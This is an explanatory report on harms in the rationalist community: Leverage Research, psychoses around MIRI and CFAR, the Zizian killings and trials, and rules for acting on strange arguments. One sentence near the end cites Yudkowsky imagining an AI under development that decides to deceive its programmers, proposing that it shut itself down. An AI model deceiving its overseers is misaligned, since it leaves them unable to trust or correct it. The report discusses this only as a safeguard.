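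By late 2018 some members of Leverage believed that harmful "intention objects" passed from person to person like germs. One man says his subgroup told him he was infecting them and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the subgroup. Earlier that year, a woman who practiced bodywork had called a meeting about its dangers, where colleagues reported panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. She wanted to slow down, but says the founder rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. He says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolize the technique. He had promised an investor that Leverage would find or create ten "masters" of their fields within three years, so slowing down could have cost it money.

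Former members disagree about how bad Leverage Research was. Several told Laurenson they were grateful to Curzi for speaking out but thought she had described other people inaccurately. Curzi believed that at least one person had suffered a breakdown, but the person she most likely meant denies it, and Laurenson found little evidence that anyone became psychotic. One researcher says that charting her beliefs about her cluster headaches greatly reduced the headaches for more than eight years. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a 2021 LessWrong post, reports both great help from charting and lasting dissociation, a feeling of being cut off from oneself. Another former member remembered kind people and the best intellectual environment of her life, and said the worst part was hate mail from rationalists and effective altruists.

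The founder broke up most of the organization in June 2019. His inquiry, published in 2022, attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulty of an intense and unusual project. Two former members who took part in the inquiry now call it a whitewash and say they have not fully recovered. One still has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive.

Laurenson is a close friend of that man and has a spiritual practice of her own, though professional fact-checkers reviewed her article. David Morris, in *Crying Through the Walls*, considers her far too friendly to Leverage, but thinks she confirms Curzi's claim that the experiments traumatized people. That claim is the best supported part of the story, since a sympathetic writer and a hostile one both accept it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a man who visited for a couple of months in 2014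 also supports some of Curzi's account. He remembered 80-hour weeks and a plan to turn members into people like Elon Musk, but heard no talk of demons.

### MIRI and CFAR

A few days after Curzi's essay, the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor (2021) wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that most of what people found shocking about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She says she had a psychotic break in October 2017, the year she left MIRI, after taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep psychological problems at once. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed large parts of the world with demonic powers, and for days she barely moved, afraid of hurting the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, followed by months of severe depression.

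Taylor connects the content of these delusions to her work. In 2017 people around her began to expect human-level AI much sooner, and MIRI became so secretive that it told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. She wanted to publish her own estimate of when AI would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that open discussion among rationalists would bring it sooner and so make it more dangerous. She asks whether it is surprising that, after more than a year of this, she came to believe she could destroy everything with subtle movements of her mind.

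She doubted that human-level AI was coming soon, and someone in the community told her this meant she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. Her case involved more than following an argument to a strange conclusion, because she was also pressured with modest epistemology for dissenting. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky would reject this way of settling questions. People who refuse to trust their own reasoning are safer only if they defer to someone reliable, and in a small group they may defer to whoever has the most status.

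Taylor counted at least three other people in the same social circle who had entered psychiatric hospitals, and a fourth who became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. She also linked two suicides to the group around the Zizians' leader. She warned against singling anyone out for blame and said she didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

Scott Alexander, writing partly as a psychiatrist, offered another explanation in the comments. He said that most and perhaps all of the people who became psychotic had been involved with the Zizians or with an informal circle to which Taylor had belonged. He said the circle saw ordinary society and MIRI as hopelessly corrupt and tried to free people from both through harrowing conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelics. He acknowledged that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. He later talked to the man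 at the center of the circle, who denied it, though both agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community.

Readers found Alexander persuasive. *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor's follow-up from December 2021, records that her earlier post's score fell from over 200 points to 61 while his comment reached 382. But a commenter claimed that at least four people who had worked with MIRI or CFAR and had never listened to the circle's ideas also had psychotic episodes. If so, the circle can't be the whole explanation. Someone who had worked at CFAR replied that they did not know who these people were.

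Taylor replied to Alexander that either one man's conversation can drive people mad, in which case Leverage's members weren't so foolish to worry about mental influence, or it can't, and the accusation against that man fails. Alexander admitted that his position was somewhat inconsistent but said he would rather leave it that way than make it consistent too early and end up wrong. Another reader suggested a way out of the dilemma, which was that perhaps one person in 10,000 has that much influence over others and everyone else can safely be ignored. Taylor replied that even so, it would be worth finding out how such people do it.

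One of MIRI's leaders wrote that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. Another commenter, whose close friend or relative had worked at both CFAR and Leverage, was very confident that Leverage had harmed more people, and in a different way. Taylor's account is good evidence of what she went through but weaker evidence of why, because she had lost sleep, taken drugs and quarreled with her community at about the same time.

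### Losing common sense

Anna Salamon had written about a milder form of the problem in January 2020, in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*. She distinguished puzzles that help people learn more about the world from puzzles that lead them to switch off part of their own or someone else's ability to see it clearly. Salamon thought that trying to understand the danger from AI could easily lead to both.

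In Anna Salamon's experience at CFAR, many people who became convinced that AI might soon transform or end the world were left disoriented. Common sense tells people to see their friends, keep up a hobby and save for old age, but the new belief seemed to make all this pointless and gave them little to replace it. Salamon, much like Phil Goetz before her, compared common sense to an immune system, and thought people who had lost part of it were easier to mislead. Anyone recruiting them for AI safety, as CFAR was, could learn to talk them out of their remaining doubts while believing that this taught them to reason.

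She gave impressions, not counts, and CFAR mostly met people who had chosen to attend. But she had built the program she was criticizing, so she had little reason to exaggerate its failings.

The loss Salamon describes can happen whether or not the AI risk argument is sound. Suppose a woman of 30 comes to believe there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires. She still has an 80 percent chance of needing a pension, so she should perhaps save slightly less. If she stops saving altogether, she has misjudged what her new belief implies. More careful reasoning would have led her to keep most of her old life.

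### Which explanation fits?

The community has produced other troubled groups. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, two of which ended up dealing with demons. According to the summary on Ground News, Brennan found that rationalist groups tend to work well when they learn to program, write papers for the public or otherwise deal with the outside world, and tend to go wrong when members spend their time in very long conversations about psychology and the group's own relationships.

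Leverage fits this pattern well. It also shows that this kind of trouble doesn't require the AI risk argument, because most of its members decided early on that nobody could do AI research safely and worked on other things. Like the circles Taylor describes, Leverage had a plan to save the world, members who constantly worked on one another's minds, and a social life that left little room for outsiders. In both, people with more status "debugged" those with less, looking for faults in their thinking, and were often also their bosses, landlords or friends. Some of Leverage's foreign employees also depended on their jobs for their visas, which would have made it hard to tell a supervisor that his theory of their minds was wrong.

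Ideas still seem to affect what people fear and how badly they take criticism. A commenter on Taylor's post noticed that many rationalists considered themselves good people because they worked on AI safety or gave to effective charities. If someone persuades such a person that the work is a fraud, she may conclude that she is evil, as several people did during their breakdowns. On this view, the argument would do less damage to someone with other reasons to think well of herself, who could respond by changing jobs.

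The community may also attract people at greater risk. A commenter on Curzi's essay wrote that the community selects for people who are easy to abuse, because they are willing to donate, to work for a good cause and to consider weird ideas. Another replied that nearly all intense moral communities have this problem, and that many religious and political ones are worse. Brennan has suggested that people become rationalists less because they think well than because they distrust authority and like knowing things that others don't. Some may also have been ill already, or about to be. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when many members moved to the Bay Area, and someone becoming ill may be drawn to strange ideas before anyone notices the illness.

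The Effective Altruism Forum post *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026) is about a different danger, political and religious movements whose members are so certain of their cause that they will use violence for it. Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for a view about tiny probabilities. Taylor and Curzi feared harming others or being harmed, and neither wanted to force a belief on anyone, so their accounts are poor evidence that taking ideas seriously leads to fanaticism in the political sense.

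Each explanation predicts a difference between people whom a researcher could in principle find and compare.

| Explanation | Whom to compare |
|---|---|
| The ideas themselves | People who accept the same ideas, inside and outside these groups |
| Isolation | Members who kept outside jobs and friends, and members who didn't |
| Authority | Groups with similar beliefs, where leaders do or don't control housing, pay and therapy |
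| Selection of vulnerable people | People who joined, and similar people who got an offer and declined |
| Prior illness | People with the same medical history who joined and who never did |

Several causes may also work together. If strange ideas harm only isolated people, comparing believers with nonbelievers across the whole community would show little effect, even though the ideas had badly harmed some believers.

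Nobody has done any of these studies, and even a simple rate of harm can't be calculated. Taylor, writing mainly about 2017 to 2019, counted at least four people, including herself, who entered psychiatric hospitals. If one young adult in 500 enters a psychiatric hospital in an ordinary year, the expected number of cases over three years is 0.9 in a circle of 150 people and nine in a circle of 1,500. Four cases would be more than four times the expected number for the smaller circle but less than half of it for the larger one. The size of the actual circle is unknown, because most of CFAR's alumni went home after their workshops and nobody has a list of the people who stayed.

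## What role did ideas play in the killings linked to the Zizians?

The Zizians are a small group around Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a blogger with a degree in computer engineering who moved to the Bay Area, spent time around CFAR and MIRI, and then turned against both. Authorities have linked members of the group to six deaths in three states since 2022. Outsiders made up the name. AP's *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026) reports that LaSota rejects it and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. No jury has yet reached a verdict in any of the criminal cases, so most claims about who killed whom are still allegations.

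### Six deaths

The quarrel became public in November 2019, when LaSota and three others in robes and masks blocked the entrance to a camp north of San Francisco where CFAR was holding a reunion. Police arrested them. Authorities allege that LaSota later faked her death to escape the charges. The journalist Andy Ngo writes in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that she staged a drowning in San Francisco Bay in 2022, which set off a large search. Ngo, who has also written a book about the group, is a hostile and partisan source.

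The violence came in four episodes:

- **November 2022, Vallejo, California.** Curtis Lind rented space to members of the group and was trying to evict them over unpaid rent. Prosecutors say several of them attacked him with blades. Lind was badly wounded but shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian.
- **December 31, 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania.** Someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home on the 30th birthday of their daughter Michelle, a member of the group. A neighbor's doorbell camera recorded a car pulling up and a voice shouting "Mom!"
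- **January 17, 2025, Vallejo.** Someone killed Lind, who was 82, before he could testify about the earlier attack.
- **January 20, 2025, Coventry, Vermont.** Border Patrol agent David Maland died in a shootout after he pulled over a car that Teresa Youngblut was driving. Another agent wounded Youngblut and killed her companion, Felix Bauckholt.

Two of the six people who died, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were members killed by people the group was fighting, so Zizians killed at most four. Ngo counts eight deaths but doesn't list them. The difference may be two suicides that Jessica Taylor had linked to LaSota's circle.

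### The cases in court

| Defendant | Main charges | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | The 2022 attack on Lind | Awaiting trial after several postponements (February 2026) |
| Maximilian Snyder | Killing Lind in 2025 | Awaiting trial (February 2026) |
| Michelle Zajko | Murdering her parents; lying to a gun dealer in Vermont; gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland | Denies killing her parents |
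| Teresa Youngblut | Murdering Maland | Pleads not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
| Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland | Free; Ngo reports that the court suspended the case |
| Jack LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive (federal); gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland | Pleads not guilty to the federal charge; Ngo reports that the court suspended the state case |

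Nobody has charged LaSota with any of the six deaths. Police arrested her with Zajko and Blank in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks near Frostburg, Maryland. She also faces an older Pennsylvania charge of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths.

Her federal case stalled in March 2026, when her lawyer told the court that she might not be mentally competent to stand trial and the judge, James Bredar, ordered an evaluation. At a hearing on November 12, 2026, she gave up her court-appointed lawyer. She will now represent herself, Fenton (2026) reported in the Baltimore Banner article *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*. Bredar warned her that she was making a big mistake. He presumably considers her competent, because a judge can't let a defendant represent herself otherwise.

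LaSota faces up to 15 years if a jury convicts her, but her former lawyer estimated a sentence of 15 to 21 months, and she had already spent about 20 months in jail. The trial date is uncertain. *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian newspaper report that draws on the Banner, gives late January 2027, while Ngo gives March 8. Ngo also reports that the Maryland state case against her stopped abruptly in August 2026.

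Prosecutors in Pennsylvania announced the charges against Zajko on June 24, 2026. She had been estranged from her parents for about a year. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that her mother texted her an apology for the rift a few hours before the shooting and got no reply. The district attorney says Zajko didn't act alone and that, even if she didn't fire the gun, she was with those who did. Blaze Media's *'Did not act alone'* (2026), another partisan report, quotes him saying that investigators don't know who the others were. Zajko wrote in a 2025 open letter that she didn't murder her parents, and she has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself.

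Youngblut's is the only capital case. Vermont abolished the death penalty more than half a century ago, but federal prosecutors can still seek it there, and in 2025 they decided to do so, according to Vermont Public's *Man to plead guilty to Northeast Kingdom double homicide, avoiding death penalty* (2026). Keays's *‘Substantial concerns’* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Youngblut's lawyer questioned the accuracy of the officers' accounts of the shooting. After 18 months the defense had received only limited evidence, and the lawyer feared that officers might delete material from their personal phones, Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reports. In late September the judge held the first hearing in more than a year, said she would supervise the exchange of evidence herself, and set the next hearing for November 23, according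 to Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026).

The California cases have moved even more slowly. According to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, by February 2026 the court had paused proceedings against Dao to decide whether Dao was competent to stand trial. Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty.

### What LaSota taught

LaSota set out her beliefs at length on a blog called Sinceriously, and the journalist Evan Ratliff described many of them in Wired in 2025. She started from rationalist ideas about AI and decision-making that she had encountered in the Bay Area and combined them with a strict form of veganism.

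In her view, killing an animal for food is morally close to killing a person. Luise also believed that animals can suffer, but this view goes much further. If a farmed chicken counts as much as a human being, then nearly everyone who eats meat takes part in mass murder. Someone who believed this might come to see ordinary society as an enemy and its laws as having no moral authority. But most people with strong views on animal rights never hurt anyone, and the victims don't fit this motive either, since none of them was a farmer or a butcher. They were a landlord, the parents of a member, and an officer who had stopped a car.

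LaSota also held that the two hemispheres of the brain are in effect two people, who can differ in values and gender. She thought that a few people are good by nature, some of them in only one hemisphere. She and a friend tried to learn to sleep with one hemisphere at a time.

There is no good evidence that one hemisphere of the brain can be kind and the other wicked, and no test for it. The hemispheres do have some independence. When surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of fibers that joins them, each half of the patient's brain can respond in experiments to things the other half hasn't seen. In everyone else, about 200 million fibers connect the two. Without a test, a follower who wanted to know whether she was good had to rely on her own feelings or on LaSota's judgment. The belief also gave her a reason to discount criticism, since a critic might not be one of the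 good people.

The third part of the doctrine came from timeless decision theory, on which Roko's basilisk also depends. LaSota concluded from it that a person should never yield to coercion. On this view, if others can predict that she will give in to a severe enough threat, they will make their threats more severe, but if they can predict that she will fight whatever the consequences, they will leave her alone.

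### When does it pay never to yield?

The reasoning is sound for a perfect predictor. Suppose that yielding to a threat costs a person D and fighting costs her F, which is larger. Anyone who expects her to yield will threaten her at every opportunity, so a policy of always yielding costs D each time. Someone who expects her to fight still threatens with probability r, so a policy of always fighting costs r × F on average. Fighting is the better policy only if:

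r × F < D, or r < D/F

If D is 1 and F is 100, r must be below 1 percent.

| Chance that someone threatens a known fighter (r) | Average cost of always yielding | Average cost of always fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 50 |

The condition is even stricter if some people wouldn't threaten her despite knowing she would yield. If only half of people would, she loses 0.5 on average by yielding, and r has to be below 0.5 percent.

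In a fight like the one in Vallejo, 100 times the demand is a modest estimate of what a tenant could lose by fighting. A tenant who leaves when evicted loses a place to park her truck and perhaps a few thousand dollars. If she attacks her landlord with a blade, she risks death or decades in prison.

The policy therefore depends on almost everyone recognizing her as a fighter. Suppose people leave her alone if they recognize her and otherwise treat her like anybody else. With D at 1 and F at 100, more than 99 percent of them have to recognize her for the policy to be worthwhile. People can't read each other's policies that well. Plenty of tenants swear that nobody will get them out, and nearly all of them leave in the end. If one in 50 means it, a landlord who hears the threat should still expect a peaceful eviction 98 percent of the time, so he goes ahead.

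People also have policies. If police gave up whenever a suspect seemed ready to die, every suspect would have a reason to seem ready to die, so police send more officers instead. When both sides have committed to never backing down, neither benefits from the other's ability to predict what it will do.

Looking ready for a fight seems to have made trouble more likely for the group, as did a reputation for violence. AP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) reports that authorities had been watching Youngblut and Bauckholt for several days before the shootout because a hotel employee had reported that both wore black tactical gear and Youngblut had a gun. In Maryland, the landowner had given LaSota and Zajko until the next morning to leave, then talked to his wife and called the state police. The trooper who came testified that the man had been afraid of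 what might happen. The trooper had grown more suspicious because of the ammunition on their gun belts and a news article about the six deaths, which a dispatcher had mentioned to him. He insisted on identifying them before they left, although LaSota had told him that they were willing to go.

Refusing to yield makes much more sense when the person refusing has little to lose. Pascal's mugger has only a story, and an AI that doesn't exist yet can't punish anyone for ignoring it, so someone who refuses them loses almost nothing and F is tiny. A person can also refuse a human bully by going to court or hanging up the phone. If her loss from doing so is three times her loss from giving in, she does better by refusing as long as r is below 33 percent.

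### How the published theories differ

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017), which develops timeless decision theory further, describes a blackmailer with a program that will publish damaging information about her and her victim, costing each of them $1 million, unless the victim pays $1,000. She predicts perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay. Someone who would refuse is never blackmailed, so refusing is the better policy.

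The result depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who will refuse. Here D/F is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1 percent. If she mistakenly starts the program against one in 500 people who would refuse, refusing costs an average of 0.002 × $1,000,000 = $2,000, twice as much as paying. By the theory's own standard, the victim should then pay. LaSota's rule has no such exception, so following it amounts to assuming that every opponent predicts nearly perfectly.

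The theory also applies only to threats that someone makes because he expects them to work. Lind wanted tenants who paid rent, or his land back, regardless of what he predicted about them. An agent who pulls over a car usually knows little about how the driver will react. Resistance can't prevent demands that people like these would make anyway, so r is close to 1 and fighting loses nearly the full F every time.

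A person choosing a policy also has more than two options. She could refuse blackmail but stop for the police and leave when a court tells her to, and others could predict this as easily as a vow to fight everyone. Nothing in timeless or functional decision theory favors the simpler vow. The theories don't specify whose losses matter, either. If she also counts the other side's injuries, F rises and fighting looks even worse.

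### Weighing the explanations

The doctrine fits only some of the alleged conduct. A group that thinks most people take part in mass murder, and that giving way once invites endless coercion, might attack a landlord instead of moving its trucks. But LaSota and her friends often gave way or fled. She allegedly faked a drowning to avoid a trial, and in Maryland three armed people were arrested without a shootout, though Zajko faces a charge of resisting arrest. If they had followed a rule of never giving way, that arrest should have been the most violent episode.

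Each episode also has an ordinary explanation. The first attack on Lind followed a dispute over rent, and his death removed a witness. Zajko had fallen out with her parents. If the government's account is right, Youngblut and Bauckholt shot at officers who might have arrested them. People who have never heard of decision theory commit crimes in similar circumstances. Ideas may still have mattered by making the defendants feel a duty to do what others in their position would only be tempted to do. At trial, prosecutors could test this with letters and messages from the time, which are better evidence than a blog or anything the defendants have written since their arrests. The judge in Youngblut's case has noted that the evidence will include material from investigations of other people in several jurisdictions.

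General rationalist ideas are easier to rule out as a cause than LaSota's version of them. Thousands of people have read Yudkowsky on decision theory, and nobody outside her circle faces charges like these. Far fewer people accepted her teaching, and an alarming proportion of them now face murder or attempted murder charges. But those who accepted it also tended to live together, break with their families and get into trouble with the police, so we can't tell from the numbers how much the teaching itself contributed. The members' gender identity, which partisan writers have stressed, explains as little about them as an engineering degree does about a terrorist, since more than a million Americans are transgender.

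Members of the group were isolated, which this report has already discussed as a general cause. They lived in trucks, wore black and had few friends outside the group. Some of this was a result of the violence, since people hiding from the police can't easily keep a job or contact their families, but Zajko's estrangement began before the violence.

The authorities describe LaSota as the apparent leader, and Ngo writes that prosecutors treat her in their filings as the link between the cases. Some evidence supports this. When police briefly detained Zajko at a Pennsylvania hotel a few weeks after her parents' deaths, LaSota was staying there too. The three defendants in Maryland have also been loyal to each other, and in January 2026 they all told the judge that they didn't want protection from their codefendants. But their loyalty doesn't show who gave orders, or that anyone did. Blank's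 lawyer has argued that the court shouldn't hold Blank just because of who he was with when police arrested him.

Nearly everything the defendants have written or said in court expresses grievance. Zajko claims that the authorities arrested her to stop her from clearing Youngblut, and blames Bauckholt's death on officers who kill without fear of punishment. LaSota has accused a judge of belonging to an organized crime ring. The members had complained of mistreatment by police since their 2019 arrest. But defendants facing long sentences have good reason to accuse the police, so these statements are weak evidence of what they felt when the killings happened.

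Mental illness is the hardest explanation to judge from outside. Lawyers or courts have raised doubts about the competence of both LaSota and Dao. LaSota's lawyer cited the accusation against the judge and her habit of equating being a fugitive with being transgender. She answered that the lawyer had earlier assured the court she was competent. Legal competence concerns whether a defendant can understand the proceedings and help with her defense now, so it doesn't settle whether she was ill years earlier, before a long stretch in jail. A woman who sincerely believed LaSota's teaching about a corrupt society might also distrust her judge that much without being ill, so LaSota's distrust hardly helps to distinguish illness from sincere belief. Losing sleep while trying to rest half a brain at a time could have made anyone more paranoid.

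On the present evidence, the doctrine probably made the violence easier to justify, but the charges don't show that it caused any particular death. The central argument was bad, because someone who had carried the calculation through to the end would have moved the trucks. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the case as typical of people who follow arguments to strange conclusions.

### The warnings

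The community discussed the group in public before anyone died in the violence. In an October 2021 comment, Scott Alexander linked most of the psychoses to the Zizians and one other circle. The comment gave readers reason to worry about the sanity of LaSota's friends, but little reason to think other people were in danger.

A more direct warning, *A community alert about Ziz*, appeared in February 2023, about two months after the Zajkos' deaths, and a user linked to it on LessWrong. It could help rationalists who were deciding whether to let LaSota or her friends stay with them. Three more people died after it appeared. Bauckholt was already close to the group, Maland had no reason to read a rationalist forum, and Lind knew firsthand how dangerous his former tenants could be and was waiting to testify about it.

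## What rules lie between following every argument and refusing them?

Anyone who accepted LaSota's rule of never yielding would have done better to ignore it, but people who ignore every strange argument also lose something. In *Taking Ideas Seriously (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, the pseudonymous writer ozymandias (2025) calls acting on abstract arguments the most dangerous of the beliefs covered in a series of Effective Altruism Forum essays about the movement. People who go by social norms and convenience will do about as well as the rest of their society, which protects them from doing worse but also keeps them from doing better. If everyone had lived that way, nobody would have abolished slavery. The essay also attributes the Zizians' violence partly to taking ideas seriously, though no one has yet shown this in court.

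### The quarrel over modesty

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) attacks modest epistemology, a respectable form of refusing arguments. The first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, asks when a person should think she might be able to do something unusually well. Suppose her doctor tells her to eat less and exercise, while some educated-sounding bloggers recommend large amounts of flavorless, high-calorie food at set times of day. Yudkowsky thinks she should ask whether anyone gains by getting the answer right. Stock prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can profit from it. Nobody could profit in the same way by correcting Japan's central bank, whose policy he thought was badly wrong.

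The best defense of modesty, Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), appeared the same autumn. It argued that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally capable person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam is 80 percent sure it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. A stranger who knew only this would do best to say 60 percent. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60 percent too, because neither has any reason to think the other is the one who is wrong. On subjects that experts study, he agrees with Huemer that amateurs should defer. Amateurs often answer that the experts are biased. Lewis asks them "How are you better?" because they may share the bias without having the experts' knowledge.

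Yudkowsky tried to write down the rule behind such advice. Under his version, a person should place herself in the broad class of people who believe something similar, such as "my way of thinking is better than average", and assume that she is as fallible as the average member, whatever else she knows about herself. He then applies the rule to dreamers, who often believe they are awake. If a third of the moments at which people believe this are dreams, the rule implies that a reader of this sentence should think there is a one in three chance that she is asleep. That conclusion is wrong because she has evidence that a dreamer lacks, even if the dreamer can't tell that it is missing.

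This refutes the rule, but Lewis doesn't need the rule. His question allows a good answer, as long as it would also persuade an outsider. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, he reduced the dispute to two claims: that experts are often unreliable enough for a careful outsider to beat them, and that the outsider can tell when. He wanted to see a record of success, and he credited the rationalists with one big win, on AI, and little else. Yudkowsky's book offered the Japanese example, in which he had followed a recognized authority, and a medical treatment he had tried on one person. Another commenter thought the record of Yudkowsky and his circle was very strong, but neither commenter had counted the failures.

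A LessWrong commenter made a related complaint, accepting epistemic learned helplessness for fields a person has no time to learn, such as ancient history, but objecting that many people had extended it to every question that seems hard. The commenter argued that someone working on an unsolved problem won't get far if she keeps stopping to multiply the odds that each assumption holds, or to remember which clever people disagree. The person they were answering replied that they thought through exotic possibilities all the time without first becoming confident in them. That view seems better, because a researcher can spend years on an idea she thinks is probably wrong.

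### The early warnings about Covid-19

In late January 2020 Matthew Barnett warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that the new coronavirus might cause a severe pandemic. A month later Jacob Falkovich urged LessWrong readers to prepare, in a post called *Seeing the Smoke*. He took the title from a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who sat alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth of those who sat with two strangers whom the experimenters had told to ignore it. Falkovich thought people were likewise ignoring the virus because nobody around them seemed worried and they were afraid of looking silly.

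On March 11 the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, and much of Europe and America soon shut down. Readers who had already bought food and medicine, or had kept their elderly parents away from crowds, had protected themselves or their families without giving up much.

But many experts had also warned about the virus. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30. In February the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch predicted that 40 to 70 percent of the world's adults would catch the virus, and a senior American health official said it would spread in the United States. A person who deferred to epidemiologists would have prepared as early as Falkovich's readers. The case is stronger evidence against copying one's neighbors than against trusting experts.

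People also remember this warning because it came true. Many people bought tinned food before 2000 because they feared that computers would fail, but few people write essays about preparing for a disaster that never arrived. If a woman spends $200 on supplies for each alarm, and one alarm in ten is real, she spends an average of $2,000 for each disaster she is ready for. That may be worth it, especially since she can eat the food. But quitting her job at each alarm would ruin her long before a real disaster came.

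### Refuse only where you have been fooled

One way to limit these drawbacks is to ignore arguments only in fields where they have misled you before. Alexander does this with ancient history. Similarly, a man who has bought three useless supplements after reading persuasive articles should ignore the next one. But he has no reason yet to ignore a persuasive argument about his pension.

But people often don't find out that they were fooled, so a clean record in a field may mean either that a person judges it well or that nobody has told her she was wrong. The rule also can't prevent a first mistake, and the nurse at the wedding could lose her savings to her first swindler. She would do better to count other people's experience as well as her own.

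### Believe freely, act slowly

Lewis and his commenters distinguish impressions from beliefs. A person's impression is how likely something seems from the evidence she has examined herself, while her belief also takes account of what other people think. Lewis wrote that someone whose impression contradicts the experts might reasonably keep believing them but investigate her impression as if it were true, because she may discover something important. She can then pursue an argument fully without risking much, and put off large, permanent steps until she knows more.

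Suppose a farmer gives a neighbor's odd new crop a 10 percent chance of working. If it works on the whole farm she will gain $100,000, and if it fails she will lose $40,000. Planting it everywhere has an expected value of:

0.1 × $100,000 − 0.9 × $40,000 = −$26,000

If a single trial field costs $2,000 and will settle the question, she can plant the rest only if the trial succeeds:

0.1 × $100,000 − $2,000 = $8,000

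The trial turns a bad bet into a good one, even though the crop is no more likely to work than it was before.

Some decisions don't allow a trial. A person who waited until April 2020 to see whether COVID-19 was serious had waited too long. It can also be hard to tell which steps are reversible, as members of Leverage Research found. Many of them suffered more from their beliefs than from acting on them, so it isn't always safe to adopt beliefs freely, even without acting on them.

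### Keep some acts forbidden

In October 2008 Yudkowsky argued that people should refuse to do certain things even when doing them seems right. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* starts from an evolutionary theory that people who overthrew a corrupt leader for the good of the tribe, and then enjoyed the power themselves, left more descendants. Humans may therefore have inherited a tendency to believe sincerely that everyone would benefit if they took charge. If so, having this belief is poor evidence that it is true. Yudkowsky calls this "running on corrupted hardware" and proposes a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

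Yudkowsky still judges the rule by its results. People who allow themselves to murder whenever it seems beneficial will do more harm than people who never consider it. Philosophers often stipulate that killing one person will certainly save five. Yudkowsky replies that no human can be that certain, but he thinks this reply is something of a dodge, because life does sometimes force such choices on people.

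Six days later, in *Ethical Injunctions*, he gave the reason in terms of probability. You should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it's right, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake. Suppose harming an innocent person really is best in one of every 10,000 situations where someone considers it. She recognizes 90 percent of those situations, and in the others she talks herself into it 1 percent of the time. When she concludes that she should do harm, the odds that she is right are:

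1/9,999 × 0.9/0.01 = 90/9,999

She reasons carefully and goes wrong only one time in a hundred, but when she concludes that the harm is justified, the probability that she is right is less than 1 percent. For that conclusion to be right even half the time, she could reach it by mistake no more than once in about 11,000 situations.

She could try to allow for her error rate and then do the harm anyway if it still seemed better on balance. Yudkowsky answers that she would be correcting her reasoning with the same unreliable brain. If an AI under development decided to deceive its programmers, he would want it to shut itself down automatically, without reconsidering whether the deception was right. He also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for looser rules. Some told him to lie about the singularity to win support. When FTX collapsed, a post on the Effective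 Altruism Forum condemned fraud and linked to his essay on ends and means.

Yudkowsky admits there are hard cases. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear program. The ferry's watchman had caught them on board but agreed to overlook them because they said they were escaping the Gestapo. One of them, Knut Haukelid, thought about warning him but didn't, because it might have endangered the mission. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky couldn't criticize Haukelid at all, though he thought Germany probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway. He also wasn't sure he could endorse rules that bind people in every possible situation.

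Deciding what to forbid is also hard. According to ozymandias, effective altruists commonly rule out murder and rape, and many also rule out some kinds of deception. The same essay mentions the view that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should avoid acts that are very wrong on some plausible theories and neutral on the others. But a ban on lying or breaking the law would have stopped people who helped slaves escape. Forbidding only a short list of ways to harm people seems safest. LaSota's vow never to yield was also a fixed rule, but it required people to fight, whereas someone can always obey a ban on killing by doing nothing.

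### Don't maximize one thing

Two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, warned against pursuing any single goal as hard as possible. This is dangerous unless you are sure you have chosen the right goal, because you will sacrifice whatever it leaves out. Effective altruists want to do the most good, but they can't measure good and disagree widely about what it is. Karnofsky thought they had mostly avoided the danger because of their good judgment and dislike of extremes, not because of their ideas. After the collapse, he wrote that he was more worried and would be less reassuring now. Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, replied to the original post that effective altruism doesn't require maximizing at all, and that maximizing was already doing substantial damage.

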